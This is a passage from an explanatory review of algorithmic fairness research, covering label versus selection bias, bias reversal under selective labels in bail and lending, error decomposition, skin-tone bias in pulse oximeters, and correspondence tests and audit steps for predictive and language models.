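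Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when labels are slightly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. In six of the eight comparisons with a fifth of the positive labels flipped, omitting the group gave a smaller gap than including it. But in five of those six, the difference was smaller than its standard deviation. In the sixth, marital status, omission narrowed the gap even when the labels were correct. This is weak evidence for leaving the group out, and the researchers warn against using their results to neglect inclusion. They recommend saving scarce data on disadvantaged groups for testing, which is sensible because nobody can measure a model's errors for a group that is missing from the test data.

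Because the researchers introduced the bias artificially, they know exactly what they changed and can attribute the change in the gap to it. But their results don't show how large either problem is in real data. Deleting a fifth of a group and flipping a fifth of its positive labels don't add equal amounts of bias, and flipping labels in only one direction was almost certain to hurt the group. The test data also kept any faults it already had, such as any effect of uneven policing on the COMPAS labels.

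The biggest limitation is that the researchers deleted people without regard to their outcomes, whereas real selection often depends on the outcome. Deleting people this way shrinks a group but leaves the relationship between its features and labels intact.

### When equal rates overshoot

In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) study selection that depends on the outcome. They start with an imaginary fair world. In one version, the same share of each group has the favourable outcome. They then either change some labels or drop some records, with probabilities that depend only on a person's group and true outcome, and ask whether a fairness method can recover the fair predictions.

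Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a job. In both groups, half have a degree. Of those with a degree, 80% are qualified, and of those without one, 20% are, so half of each group is qualified. The employer has records for everyone in A but is missing the records of half of B's qualified people, both with and without degrees. B's records then contain 30 people with a degree, 20 of them qualified, and 45 without, 5 of them qualified. A model trained on these records would give B's applicants with a degree a 67% chance of being qualified instead of 80%, and those without one 11% instead of 20%.

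Requiring the same average prediction for both groups, a common remedy, would push B's scores above the truth. A perfectly correct model would average 50% on A's records but only 44% on B's, because B's records contain too few graduates. Favier and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever selection works against one group and not the other, provided the features help predict the outcome. Label bias does not cause it, because changing labels leaves the actual mix of graduates and non-graduates unchanged. Under label bias, matching the averages is the right goal if the groups really are equal.

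Their experiments on artificial data partly agree with the theory. A method that trains a model to conceal group membership performed best under label bias, but under selection bias it left one group at a disadvantage. Another method, reweighing, gives extra weight to combinations of group and outcome that are too rare in the data. In the job example, counting each of B's recorded qualified people twice would restore the true proportions. Reweighing should therefore suit selection bias, but it did worse than expected. The researchers could only guess that their type of model responded poorly to weights.

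A reanalysis of an earlier experiment suggests a more practical remedy. One method kept working under selection bias because it measured the gap between groups on a separate, representative sample, which needed no labels. An employer could collect such a sample by recording who applies, without finding out how each applicant would have performed.

The data can sometimes rule out label bias as the only cause of a gap between groups. In one of Favier and colleagues' invented datasets, 71% of men and 27% of women have the favourable label. Every man with a doctorate has it and no man with only a bachelor's degree does, so random flipping of labels cannot have affected the men, and their true rate must be 71%. No woman with only a bachelor's degree has the label, but two thirds of women with doctorates do, so flipping can have removed at most a third of women's favourable labels. Their true rate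 is therefore at most 41%, which means the true rates were already unequal before any label bias. The argument assumes that the chance of a flip does not depend on the degree, and small samples would make it less certain.

Real cases are harder to classify. The Dutch tax administration used a model to choose which recipients of childcare benefits to audit, and falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. This disproportionately affected people without Dutch nationality. The training data relied heavily on tips from the public, and Favier and colleagues suggest that people may have reported foreigners more readily than Dutch citizens who did the same thing, which would be selection bias. If unproven tips were also recorded as fraud, the labels were biased too.

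### How strict judges can produce a lenient model

Bail is the standard example of selective labels. A court finds out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases that defendant before trial. Rambachan and colleagues argue that if judges discriminate against Black defendants, a model trained on those judges' decisions may favour Black defendants instead.

Suppose defendants with identical court files fall into five equally common groups. From things in the courtroom that the files leave out, the judge correctly estimates the groups' chances of missing court at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The average is 30% for both Black and white defendants. The judge releases white defendants with a risk of up to 40%, but Black defendants only up to 20%. The released white defendants then have an average risk of 25%, and the released Black defendants 15%.

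A model trained on released defendants, with race as an input, will learn these two averages. If the court then releases everyone with a predicted risk below 20%, it will release every Black defendant with this file and none of the white defendants with it. If the judge had treated the groups alike, the model would have predicted 25% for both.

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom*, prove a general version of this result. In the bail setting, let m be the average risk of defendants with a given file and race, and let u be the amount by which the judge's estimate for one defendant differs from m. The judge releases a defendant if m + u is no higher than c − τ, where c is the usual limit and τ is the extra strictness towards Black defendants. The average risk of the Black defendants released is

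m + E[u | u ≤ c − τ − m]

As τ rises, the cut-off for u falls, so the average of u below it falls or stays the same. The model's prediction for Black defendants therefore falls or stays the same, while its prediction for white defendants does not change. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal".

The theorem compares a more biased judge with a less biased one. In summarising the bail case, Rambachan and colleagues say that released Black defendants are safer than released white defendants, but the theorem does not prove this. It is true in the example because the two groups have the same underlying risk.

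A model can favour a group and still be inaccurate about it. In the example, the prediction is 15 points too low for Black defendants and 5 points too low for white defendants. Police searches work differently. Officers who are biased against Black pedestrians search more of them, including many who look harmless. The records therefore overstate the risk of Black pedestrians in general by less than they would without that bias, which makes the model both more favourable to them and more accurate.

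### When the reversal fails

The proof requires that outcomes exist only for people who received a certain decision, that the decision maker holds one group to a different threshold, and that the decision maker uses information missing from the data. It also assumes that the outcomes are accurate, that there is plenty of data, and that the model is trained on the recorded outcomes without correcting for selection. Changing what the model predicts can bring the original bias back, as the example with the same five kinds of defendant shows.

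| What the model learns to predict | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Missing court, released defendants only | 25% | 15% |
| Detention by the judge | 20% | 60% |
| Missing court, if everyone detained counts as having missed it | 40% | 66% |
| Missing court, if everyone detained counts as having appeared | 20% | 6% |

Rambachan and Roth prove that a model trained to predict the human decision inherits its bias. This matters for hiring, where developers often train models to imitate recruiters. They prove the same for police searches when the data lists everyone officers did not search as carrying nothing. Some medical models similarly treat untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group less, that group will look healthier than it is. The last two rows of the table show that the direction of the bias depends on which value replaces the missing outcome.

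Removing race from the inputs also changes the result. If the groups in the example are the same size, a model without race would predict about 22% for everyone with this file, so the judge's strictness towards Black defendants would help white defendants just as much. If the files vary more, the gap between groups can move either way, depending on whether the Black defendants whom a stricter judge would detain have files more like those of other Black defendants or those of white defendants.

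Not all discrimination works through a threshold. For example, if a manager hired only those women who interviewed badly, a model trained on his hires would inherit his bias. Rambachan and Roth show that their result holds despite some random error in the decision maker's judgement, but they note that stereotypes, or noisier judgements about one group, could lead to different conclusions. Their result also doesn't cover officers who plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore evidence against white ones, because that would bias the label.

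To illustrate the theorem, they used records of New York police stops between 2008 and 2013. They kept only stops that led to a search, then pretended that some searches had not happened, using different risk thresholds for Black and white pedestrians. As the simulated bias against Black pedestrians grew, a model trained on the remaining search results placed fewer of them in the riskier half. Models that predicted the search itself, or a search that found something, placed more of them there. The simulation shows that the effect can appear in a real dataset of limited size. It is weak evidence of how the police actually choose whom to search, because the researchers built the threshold rule into the data.

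### Why checking only approved people can mislead

Selective labels also affect the audit. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups, A and B, apply for a loan, and 60 in each group would repay. A lender approves 50 people in A, of whom 45 repay, and 20 in B, of whom 18 repay.

| Measure | A, approved only | B, approved only | A, all applicants | B, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
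| Correct decisions | 90% | 90% | 80% | 56% |
| Good borrowers who got a loan | 100% | 100% | 75% | 30% |

The lender can calculate only the first two columns, which show no difference between the groups, although it turned away 42 good borrowers in B and 15 in A. The last row is the most misleading, because everyone in the approved group got a loan by definition. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that this measure always shows no gap among approved people, and that for the other two measures, no gap among approved people does not guarantee no gap overall. A lender that tries to minimise the gap among the people it approves could therefore learn to hide the disparity.

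An obvious solution is to predict the missing outcomes. But the errors in those predictions affect the measured gap in proportion to each group's rejection rate. If r is a group's rejection rate and ε is the average error of the predictions for its rejected members, then for the share of each group that would repay,

measured gap = true gap + (r_B ε_B − r_A ε_A)

Suppose the predictions understate repayment by 10 points among rejected applicants in both groups. The lender rejected half of A and 80% of B, so it would estimate that 55% of A and 52% of B would repay, when the true rate is 60% in both. The false 3-point gap appears because the error affects a larger share of B.

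Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the errors for rejected people by giving more weight to approved people with similar features. Their method also encourages the lender to approve some applicants it is unsure about, so that it learns more about people it would otherwise reject. In partly simulated settings, where each round of decisions affects the next round of applicants, the method did about as well as a system with access to every outcome. However, it assumes that decisions depend only on recorded information. This assumption fails when a loan officer or judge acts on information missing from the file, and such private information causes the reversal in the bail example.

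### Putting limits on the missing outcomes

An auditor who can't rule out private information can still calculate a range for the share of each group's good borrowers who got a loan. In the loan example, the 80 rejected applicants in B might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so B's share is between 18% (18 of 98) and 100% (18 of 18). A's share is between 47% and 100%. These ranges need no assumptions, but they are too wide to show whether the lender treats the groups differently.

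*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) narrows such ranges by limiting how far the missing outcomes can differ from the recorded ones. Suppose the auditor assumes that rejected applicants are at least a third as likely to repay as approved ones, but no more likely than them. Between 30% and 90% of rejected applicants would then repay, and the share of good borrowers who got a loan would be between 50% and 75% in A and between 20% and 43% in B. These ranges do not overlap, so if the assumption holds, the lender approves a smaller share of good borrowers in B than in A. The full method sets the limits separately for people with different recorded features.

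Other information can replace a guess about the ratio:

- **A related outcome that is available for everyone.** A bank may know whether a rejected mortgage applicant defaulted on a credit card. Suppose that the two outcomes differ for 5% of approved applicants, and that 12% of rejected applicants defaulted on a card. If the outcomes differ equally often for rejected applicants, between 7% and 17% of them would have defaulted on the mortgage.
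- **Random assignment to decision makers.** Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, and one lenient judge releases 90% of defendants. If 18% of all the defendants assigned to this judge are released and then miss court, the true rate must be between 18% and 28%, because the only unknown outcomes are those of the 10% in detention. Random assignment means that this range applies to the other judges' defendants as well.

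Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy applied the ratio method to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Only about a third led to a loan, because the bank rejected some applicants and others turned down its offer. Among the loans it made, a credit score's average squared error was 24% higher for applicants with below-median incomes. The researchers then assumed that applicants without a loan were at least as likely to default as similar applicants with one, but no more than a set number of times as likely. As they raised that upper limit, the score remained less accurate for poorer applicants until the limit reached 1.69, beyond which the data no longer ruled out equal accuracy.

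Someone who knows the lending business would have to judge whether 1.69 is plausible, because it can't be determined from the bank's records. The choice of measure also matters, since the score ranked defaulters above other borrowers almost equally well across income groups to begin with. If the bank lent only to the least risky third, allowing for default rates up to twice as high when building the score would change the decision for about 10% of applications.

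### Comparing two algorithms without knowing the outcomes

A regulator may only need to know whether an alternative to an algorithm is better, not exactly how accurate the algorithm is. US employment law, for example, can require an employer to replace a selection procedure if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer's legitimate interests. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out when an alternative is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

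Their test assumes that the existing algorithm would have been right about everyone whose outcome is missing. Suppose an algorithm would reject all 100 applicants of a certain type. In the past, loan officers approved 80 such people, and 72 repaid. The test assumes that the other 20 would all have defaulted. Rejecting everyone would then be wrong 72 times and approving everyone 28 times, so approval is better even under the assumption least favourable to it. If the officers had approved only 40 people, of whom 36 repaid, the same assumption would give 36 errors for rejection and 64 for approval. Approving everyone might still be better, but the data could not show it.

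The full test checks whether an alternative would make fewer errors in both groups without widening the difference between their selection rates. If so, Liu and colleagues show how to construct the one with the largest guaranteed improvement. Unlike Valdrighi and colleagues' method, the test allows for decisions based on private information. But it requires some recorded successes and some recorded failures among every type of applicant, so it does not work for types that nobody has ever approved. The paper is a draft from October 2026 and does not yet apply the test to real data. It also measures fairness only by selection rates, which do not account for differences in need.

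## Errors that belong to the model, and why they can look like label bias

Even with an accurate label and a representative sample, a model can predict badly for one group. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Irene Chen, Fredrik Johansson and David Sontag split a model's average error in each group into noise, bias and variance, which need different fixes. They treat the recorded outcome as correct, so their method can find only errors in how a model predicts the label.

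### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose half of the patients with a certain record need 6 hours of nursing and the other half need 10. The best possible prediction is 8 hours, which is always wrong by 2. The average squared error of the best possible prediction is the *noise*, which is 4 here.

A model learns from one sample of patients, and another sample would have produced a slightly different model. Suppose half of all possible samples lead to a prediction of 5 and half to a prediction of 9. The average prediction is 7, which is 1 below the best prediction, 8. The square of this distance is the *bias* in the statistical sense, here 1. Each prediction is 2 away from the average, so the *variance*, or average squared distance from 7, is 4. The model's expected squared error is the sum of the noise in the outcome, the bias and the variance, 4 + 1 + 4 = 9.

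Averaging each part over everyone in a group gives

error gap = difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance

This is a gap in accuracy, not the gap in average scores that the earlier formulas broke down. A similar formula holds for yes-or-no predictions, except that variance sometimes reduces the error. If the usual prediction for a person is wrong, an unstable model will occasionally be right by chance.

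| Part that differs | Typical cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Too few examples of the group for a very flexible model | More people from that group |
| Bias | A model too simple for the group's pattern | A more flexible model |
| Noise | Features that say little about the group's outcomes | New features |

The loss function can also concentrate the bias in a small group. Suppose a certain blood result goes with 10 hours of need in group A and 20 in group B, 90% of patients belong to A, and the model uses a single formula for everyone. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 11, so the squared bias is 1 for A and 81 for B. If the loss function gave the two groups equal weight, the prediction would be 15 and the squared bias would be 25 for each, which is better for B but worse for A. A model that could learn a separate pattern for each group would avoid this trade-off.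 Chi and colleagues show that minimising overall error generally leaves groups with unequal errors when their outcomes follow different distributions.

They also show why giving both groups the same distribution of predictions is a poor fix. If the groups' average outcomes differ by 4 points, their mean squared errors must then add up to at least 8. For example, a model that predicts the midpoint for everyone is off by 2 on average in each group, so each group's mean squared error is at least 4.

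Noise is the hardest part to reduce. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, a model can have equal errors across them only if it gets new information or predicts less accurately than it could for at least one group. Many fairness methods do the latter by adding errors for the group that the model predicts best. The researchers consider this unjustifiable when, for example, doctors use the score to judge how ill a patient is.

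### Finding out which part is responsible

Developers can estimate variance by retraining a model on many random subsets of the data. Noise and bias are harder to separate because nobody knows the best possible prediction. But noise does not depend on the model, so it cancels out when developers compare two models on the same data. They can also plot each group's error against n, the number of training examples. The error usually follows a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ, where δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind.

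Chen and colleagues tried this on US census records, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men, and wrongly classed 3% of lower-earning women and 11% of lower-earning men as high earners. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%. They estimate that unlimited data would shrink this gap only a little further, to about 4 percentage points, and leave the gap in false positives almost unchanged at about 8.

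Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, while in other occupations the figures were 54% and 46%. The recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case adding more detailed job categories could help.

A second case shows that sample size does not explain every gap in accuracy. The researchers trained a model on clinical notes to predict which of 25,879 intensive care patients would die in hospital. White patients made up 71% of the data, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3%. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, but very different error rates. In a third case, a model predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, with a mean squared error of 0.36 for women's books and 0.22 for men's. In this case, the researchers estimate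 that more reviews of women's books could eliminate the gap.

Chen and colleagues conclude that collecting data is often better than constraining the model. Chi and colleagues object that collecting data may be too expensive or impossible in fields such as education and autonomous driving.

### Pulse oximeters

Pulse oximeters are designed to measure the right quantity, blood oxygen, but their readings are inaccurate for some patients. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, compared readings from five fingertip devices with blood samples from 903 patients in English intensive care units. They measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity. On average, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin.

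Such a small shift matters near a threshold. England's health service had given these devices to covid patients at home and told them to seek help if the reading was 94% or lower. When a patient's true level was 92% or lower, the devices still read above 94% in 1% to 27% of measurements on lighter skin and 8% to 62% on darker skin, depending on the device. False alarms were less common on darker skin.

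Obermeyer and colleagues suggested that pulse oximeters fail because their makers calibrated them mainly on White patients. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, agree that about 85% of the people in a typical calibration sample have light skin. But they argue that a different sample would only change which patients get inaccurate readings.

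Their explanation starts with the light. An oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and measures how much each varies with the pulse. It divides the red variation by the infrared variation to get a ratio R, and then calculates

oxygen reading = C₁ − C₂ × R

The maker chooses the constants C₁ and C₂ by testing the device on volunteers. The device's light-emitting diodes produce a band of wavelengths, usually more than 20 nanometres wide. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs more of the shorter wavelengths, so the light that gets through is shifted towards longer ones. At these wavelengths, blood with oxygen and blood without it differ less in how much red light they absorb, so R falls and the reading rises. If the maker fitted the constants mainly to people with dark skin, the readings would be too low for people with light skin and cause false alarms.

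*Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* supports the first part of this account with an experiment on live pigs, which found that pigment makes the red-light signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen.

Benner and colleagues say that no calibration sample can avoid the error with current light sources. This claim assumes that the device uses one pair of constants for everyone. A device that also measured skin tone could in principle use different constants for different patients, but that would correct only the average error. In the pooled results they use, readings are too high by an average of 1.16 points for Black patients and 0.44 for White patients, with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80. The mean squared errors are therefore about 21.4 and 14.6. Scatter accounts for 5.6 of the difference of 6.8, and the average error accounts for the other 1.2.

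Benner and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to the uneven distribution of melanin, which makes the reading change when the sensor moves slightly. Some of the scatter may come from differences in skin tone among Black patients, which constants set for each patient could correct. At a reading of 94%, the pooled figures imply a 14% chance that a Black patient's true level is below 88%, compared with 7% for a White patient. Reducing Black patients' average error to that of White patients would lower the 14% chance only to about 11%.

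They propose using light of a single wavelength, such as a laser's, and estimate that this would reduce the number of patients who get a normal reading despite dangerously low oxygen by 83% among Black patients and 65% among White patients. They calculated these figures by drawing a straight line through the two groups' averages and extending it to skin with no melanin, not by testing a device. The pilot study *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* also supports this approach, although it notes that earlier studies give conflicting estimates of the bias in any given device.

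So the Playbook put oximeters in the right category, but its suggested cause is at best incomplete. The light source makes the readings depend on skin colour, and the calibration sample helps determine which patients get the wrong readings. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has concentrated on the sample. Its 2013 guidance asked makers to test a device on at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin, according to MedTech Dive. Its 2025 draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, recommends at least 150 people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. If Benner and colleagues are right, these larger tests will do more to reveal the error than to remove it.

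### Is bias only a data problem?

Yann LeCun said of the Obama picture that systems are biased when their data is biased, a view Stinson describes as popular among AI researchers. *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (2020) similarly states that unfairness is much more likely to come from data than from algorithms, but attributes this only to unnamed "studies". The experiments by Chen and colleagues support this view better, because more data both narrowed some gaps and improved accuracy.

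Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, argues that fixing the data has practical limits because real data is messy and developers cannot foresee every feature that will cause harm. *Bias in the Machine?* restates her point as a requirement that developers know in advance which sensitive attributes matter and have complete, reliable records of them.

Hooker therefore wants developers to examine their own design choices, such as how long to train a model. Models tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, so stopping early can reduce accuracy more for a small group than for a large one. Another choice is whether to use differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can influence the model. This protects individuals but also weakens patterns that appear in only a few records. Chi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained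 this way had a wider accuracy gap between groups.

Both choices may do their damage because the group is small in the data. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) tests this with balanced data. It first estimates how hard each group is to predict by training a separate model on each one, then trains a single model on equal numbers from every group. In a comparison of four income groups, the single model did worse on the poorest group, relative to most of the others, than the separate models had suggested. The size of this effect varied between models trained on the same data, so the data cannot explain that variation, although it may explain why some groups were harder to predict to begin with.

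Developers can also introduce bias when they choose between finished models. *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* (2021) found, in work with medical images, that the measure used to compare models can bias this choice. For example, suppose 90% of patients belong to group A and the rest to group B. One model is right for 92% of A and 80% of B, and another is right for 88% of each. Developers would choose the first if they compared overall accuracy (90.8% against 88%), but the second if they compared accuracy in the worst-served group (80% against 88%).

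Changing the training data, as LeCun suggests, or the algorithm, as his critics suggest, can reduce the bias even if the other stays the same. Suppose 80% of the faces in a training set are white, and a blurred picture is equally compatible with faces of any colour. A program that always returns the most likely face will return a white one every time, whereas one that picks at random from the compatible faces will return a white one 80% of the time.

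Part of the disagreement is about the word "algorithm". Stinson grants that pure mathematics cannot be biased, but uses the word to mean a set of rules for a particular task, which can be biased. By this definition, the claim that bias comes only from data is false. The weaker claim, that better data usually helps more than a better model, may be true, but nobody in this dispute has counted enough systems to show it. *Biased Programmers?* (2020), which treats both biased data and biased programmers as likely causes, makes a case for settling such questions by experiment instead of theory.

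### What a correspondence test measures

Model error is easy to mistake for label bias in a correspondence test, which compares decisions on two versions of a case that differ only in signs of group membership. In a well-known 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers job applications that were identical except for the name. Applicants with names such as Lakisha or Jamal got significantly fewer callbacks than those with names such as Emily or Greg.

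The same test on a model shows that the model responds to signs of group membership. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) show in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that a model can respond this way even when its labels are fair, so this result doesn't establish that the model learned the response from biased decisions in its training data.

The researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy from the 2025–2026 admissions cycle. Admissions officers had given each application a score from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then created biased labels by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting an average of b from women's. An advantage of b therefore widens the gap between men and women by 2b.

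They converted each applicant's CV, essays, references and transcripts into about 1,000 numbers for a model to learn from, using an *embedding*, a general-purpose tool that represents a text's content numerically. They left out gender itself. For the correspondence test, they made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles, family terms such as "son" and "daughter", and gendered jobs and organisations.

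### The formula for the measured bias

Let Y be an applicant's true score, R the numbers that represent the application, and π the probability, given R, that the applicant is a man. The label adds b for a man and subtracts b for a woman, so the best prediction of the label is

E[Y | R] + bπ − b(1 − π) = E[Y | R] + b(2π − 1)

Changing an application from female to male affects both terms. The average change in E[Y | R] is the *baseline*, the bias that the test would find in a model trained on the true scores. The other term changes by 2b times the change in π. The researchers estimated a baseline of −0.64 points and an average change in π of 0.91, because the embeddings identified gender almost perfectly. This gives

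measured bias = −0.64 + 2b × 0.91

A positive result means that the model favours the male version. The following table applies the formula to several values of b.

| Advantage b | Gap added to the labels, in men's favour | Bias the test would find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.64 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.28 |
| 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | +1.18 |
| 2.50 | 5.00 | +3.91 |

The measured bias is zero when b = 0.64 / (2 × 0.91), or about 0.35. At that point the labels favour men by 0.7 points and the model has learned nearly all of this, but an auditor who ran the test would find no bias. If b is smaller, the measured bias has the wrong sign. At b = 0.2, the test indicates a bias against men although the labels are biased against women.

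The value of b at which the two biases cancel is uncertain. The researchers report a baseline of −0.64 ± 0.56 without stating whether 0.56 is a standard error or a wider margin. If the baseline lies between −1.20 and −0.08, that value is between 0.04 and 0.66. If 0.56 is one standard error, a 95% interval would include zero, so there may be no baseline bias. The formula still shows that a test result of zero cannot rule out label bias unless the auditor knows the baseline. When the baseline and the label bias point in the same direction, the test overstates the label bias.

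### Why fair labels can give a biased result

A baseline bias can arise when the model lacks information that matters to the outcome and differs between men and women. Suppose public service experience is worth 2 points, and 60% of women and 30% of men have it. If the model can detect gender but not public service, its best prediction will be 0.6 points higher for women than for otherwise similar men. Changing "she" to "he" will then lower the score by 0.6, even though the officers never considered gender.

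For models that add up weighted features, Isley and colleagues prove that the measured bias can be calculated by multiplying each feature's average change between the two versions by its weight, then adding up the results. This sum can differ from zero even when the labels are completely fair.

The admissions data fits this explanation. When the researchers gave the model more detailed information, including past grades that the embeddings captured poorly, the bias almost disappeared. The officers' own scores, adjusted for these details, differed by only 0.17 points between men and women (95% interval −0.07 to 0.41).

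The baseline is still a fault in the model. A man with years of public service would lose points because other men have less of it, and the model may violate a law against treating people differently by gender even if it is accurate on average. But recording public service would fix this, while replacing the labels would not, because they were already correct.

### Passing the test without being fair

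Isley and colleagues also tried several ways of making a model pass the test, including removing the signs of gender before creating the embeddings. A model trained on such applications must pass, because the male and female versions become identical. But another model, given the edited applications of a randomly chosen man and woman, could still identify which was which 81% of the time. The admissions model could therefore still learn much of the bias in the labels from subtler differences in the text.

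Another method averaged each applicant's predictions for the male and female versions. This also guarantees a pass, but it removed the points that the baseline had given women. Those points were a proxy for real qualifications, so the method admitted substantially fewer women and a weaker class than the best alternative.

That alternative was a *rubric*, a list of 396 features that admissions officers consider relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of a reference. A language model extracted these features from each application. Models trained on the rubric showed almost no bias on the test, no matter how large an advantage the researchers had added for men. The classes these models admitted also had the highest scores and the most women. With the ordinary embeddings and a 2.5-point advantage for men, almost no women were in the top fifth.

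The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, because the researchers derived it from the officers' scoring guide and then judged the results by the officers' scores. They repeated the analysis with first-year grades in quantitative courses, and the rubric again selected stronger students than the embeddings did. However, these grades exist only for people who enrolled.

The rubric did not protect against every kind of label bias. In another simulation, the researchers raised the labels of applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric model again showed almost no bias on the test, since changing a name or pronoun does not change a degree. But it learned to overvalue those subjects, and as the researchers raised those labels further, the classes it selected eventually became weaker than those chosen with the embeddings.

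### Amazon's abandoned hiring tool

Amazon abandoned a recruiting algorithm after discovering that it penalised CVs containing the word "women's" and marked down graduates of women's colleges. According to *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle*, the engineers had trained it on ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and compared applicants with the company's mostly male engineering department. The usual explanation is label bias, meaning that the tool learned a prejudice from past hiring decisions.

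Isley and colleagues point out that missing information could have had the same effect. Suppose Amazon's past decisions were fair, but the tool could not detect a programming skill that more of the male applicants had. The word "women's" would then help it predict who lacked the skill, and a woman who had the skill would still lose points. The baseline in the admissions study favoured women, but the same formula could also produce one that favours men.

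A third possible cause is that the data included few women. This could make the tool's estimates for women unstable, although instability alone would be as likely to help women as to harm them. The penalty for the word "women's" is consistent with all three causes, and it was unfair whichever was responsible. To identify the cause, an investigator would need Amazon's data, including some measure of how well applicants could do the job. Amazon needed a new label if the past decisions were at fault, but if the tool lacked information about a skill, it needed a new feature, and a new label would have left the penalty in place.

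### Tests of language models

Employers can now ask a language model to judge an application directly, without training it on their own past decisions. An auditor can still run a correspondence test, but usually has no single label to examine, because the model learned from large amounts of text and several later rounds of training. This makes the baseline and the label bias even harder to separate.

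Recent audits have improved the test in two ways. Isley and colleagues vary many signs of gender instead of names alone, an approach they took from a 2025 audit of language models in hiring by Gaebler, Goel and others. They also cite a 2025 study of algorithmic hiring by Xu, Li and Jiang as an example of work that uses CVs graded by people against a rubric. These grades give the auditor an independent measure of quality, so a model's response to a name is no longer the only evidence.

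In a small test of this kind, Isley and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract the rubric features from male and female versions of the same CVs, essays and references. Average differences were close to zero for most features, but a few showed detectable shifts. The differences may have been so small partly because extracting a grade or a job title leaves little room for guessing from gender.

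A test in social care shows a clearer gap. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes how the researcher Rickman took 617 real records of people in long-term care, changed only the pronouns and gendered terms, and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described men's cognitive decline and risk of fractures objectively, but for women it described the same facts more softly, as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such gap on the same records. Missing information is a less convincing explanation here than in admissions, because a summary should only restate what is in the record.

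## The tests an audit runs, and in what order

Missing information and biased labels can both affect the result of a correspondence test, and a score that predicts the wrong thing well will pass any check of accuracy against its label. An auditor therefore needs several tests to find the source of a gap, ordered so that each result narrows down the possibilities. Obermeyer and colleagues set out most of this sequence in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*. They concentrate on the label, but an auditor can extend their steps to the other parts of a system.

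### The sequence

1. Write down the ideal target. The auditor asks which decision the score informs and what would be most useful to the person making it. A clinic that predicts missed appointments, for example, may want to know who will choose not to come, as opposed to who will have no way of getting there.
2. Find the actual label. The people who use a score often don't know what it predicts. In the Playbook's example, a team says that its "risk engine" predicts risk, and only the developer's promotional material reveals that it predicts next year's medical costs.
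3. Check calibration by group on the label. The auditor compares each group's share of the training data with its share of the people being scored, then sorts people by score and compares the groups' average labels at each level.
4. Check calibration by group on the best available measure of the ideal target. This is the same comparison with a different outcome. It is worth repeating with several measures, because each has its own weaknesses.
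5. Compare the label with the ideal target directly, ignoring the score. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they compared the costs of equally sick Black and White patients.
6. Retrain the model with one part changed at a time: the label, the sample, the features or the type of model. Changing the threshold requires no retraining. The auditor tests every version on the same people and repeats steps 3 and 4.

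The auditor defines the ideal target first because someone who had already seen the results could pick whichever target supported a preferred conclusion. Defining it can take a lot of work. To check how an emergency department decided which patients to see first, Obermeyer and colleagues asked doctors and experienced nurses which conditions they would not want to miss. They translated the answers into diagnoses and test results in patients' records. The existing method was much better at catching these conditions in White patients than in Black patients.

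Sometimes the records contain the ideal target for only some people. One organisation wanted to find patients with high blood sugar but had results only for those whose doctors had tested them. It trained a model on the tested patients, used it to score the untested ones, and planned to send home-testing kits to those with the highest scores. The kit results would also help check whether the model works for people who rarely see a doctor. If no adequate label exists and nobody can collect one, the Playbook advises organisations to consider suspending the score.

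### What each pattern suggests

| Pattern | Likely source | Another explanation | Test to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with the same score differ on the label | The model, its features or the sample | The programme changed the outcomes of the people it selected | Repeat the check on data from before the programme |
| Groups with the same score match on the label but differ on the ideal target | The label | The measure of the ideal target misses more cases in one group | Use a second measure with different weaknesses |
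| Groups match on both, but one has higher scores on average | Base rates | Both measures understate the same group's need | Examine a random sample of people directly |
| Groups match on both, but the gap in places is much larger than the gap in need | The threshold | The score ranks people less accurately in one group | Compare ranking accuracy by group, then move the threshold |
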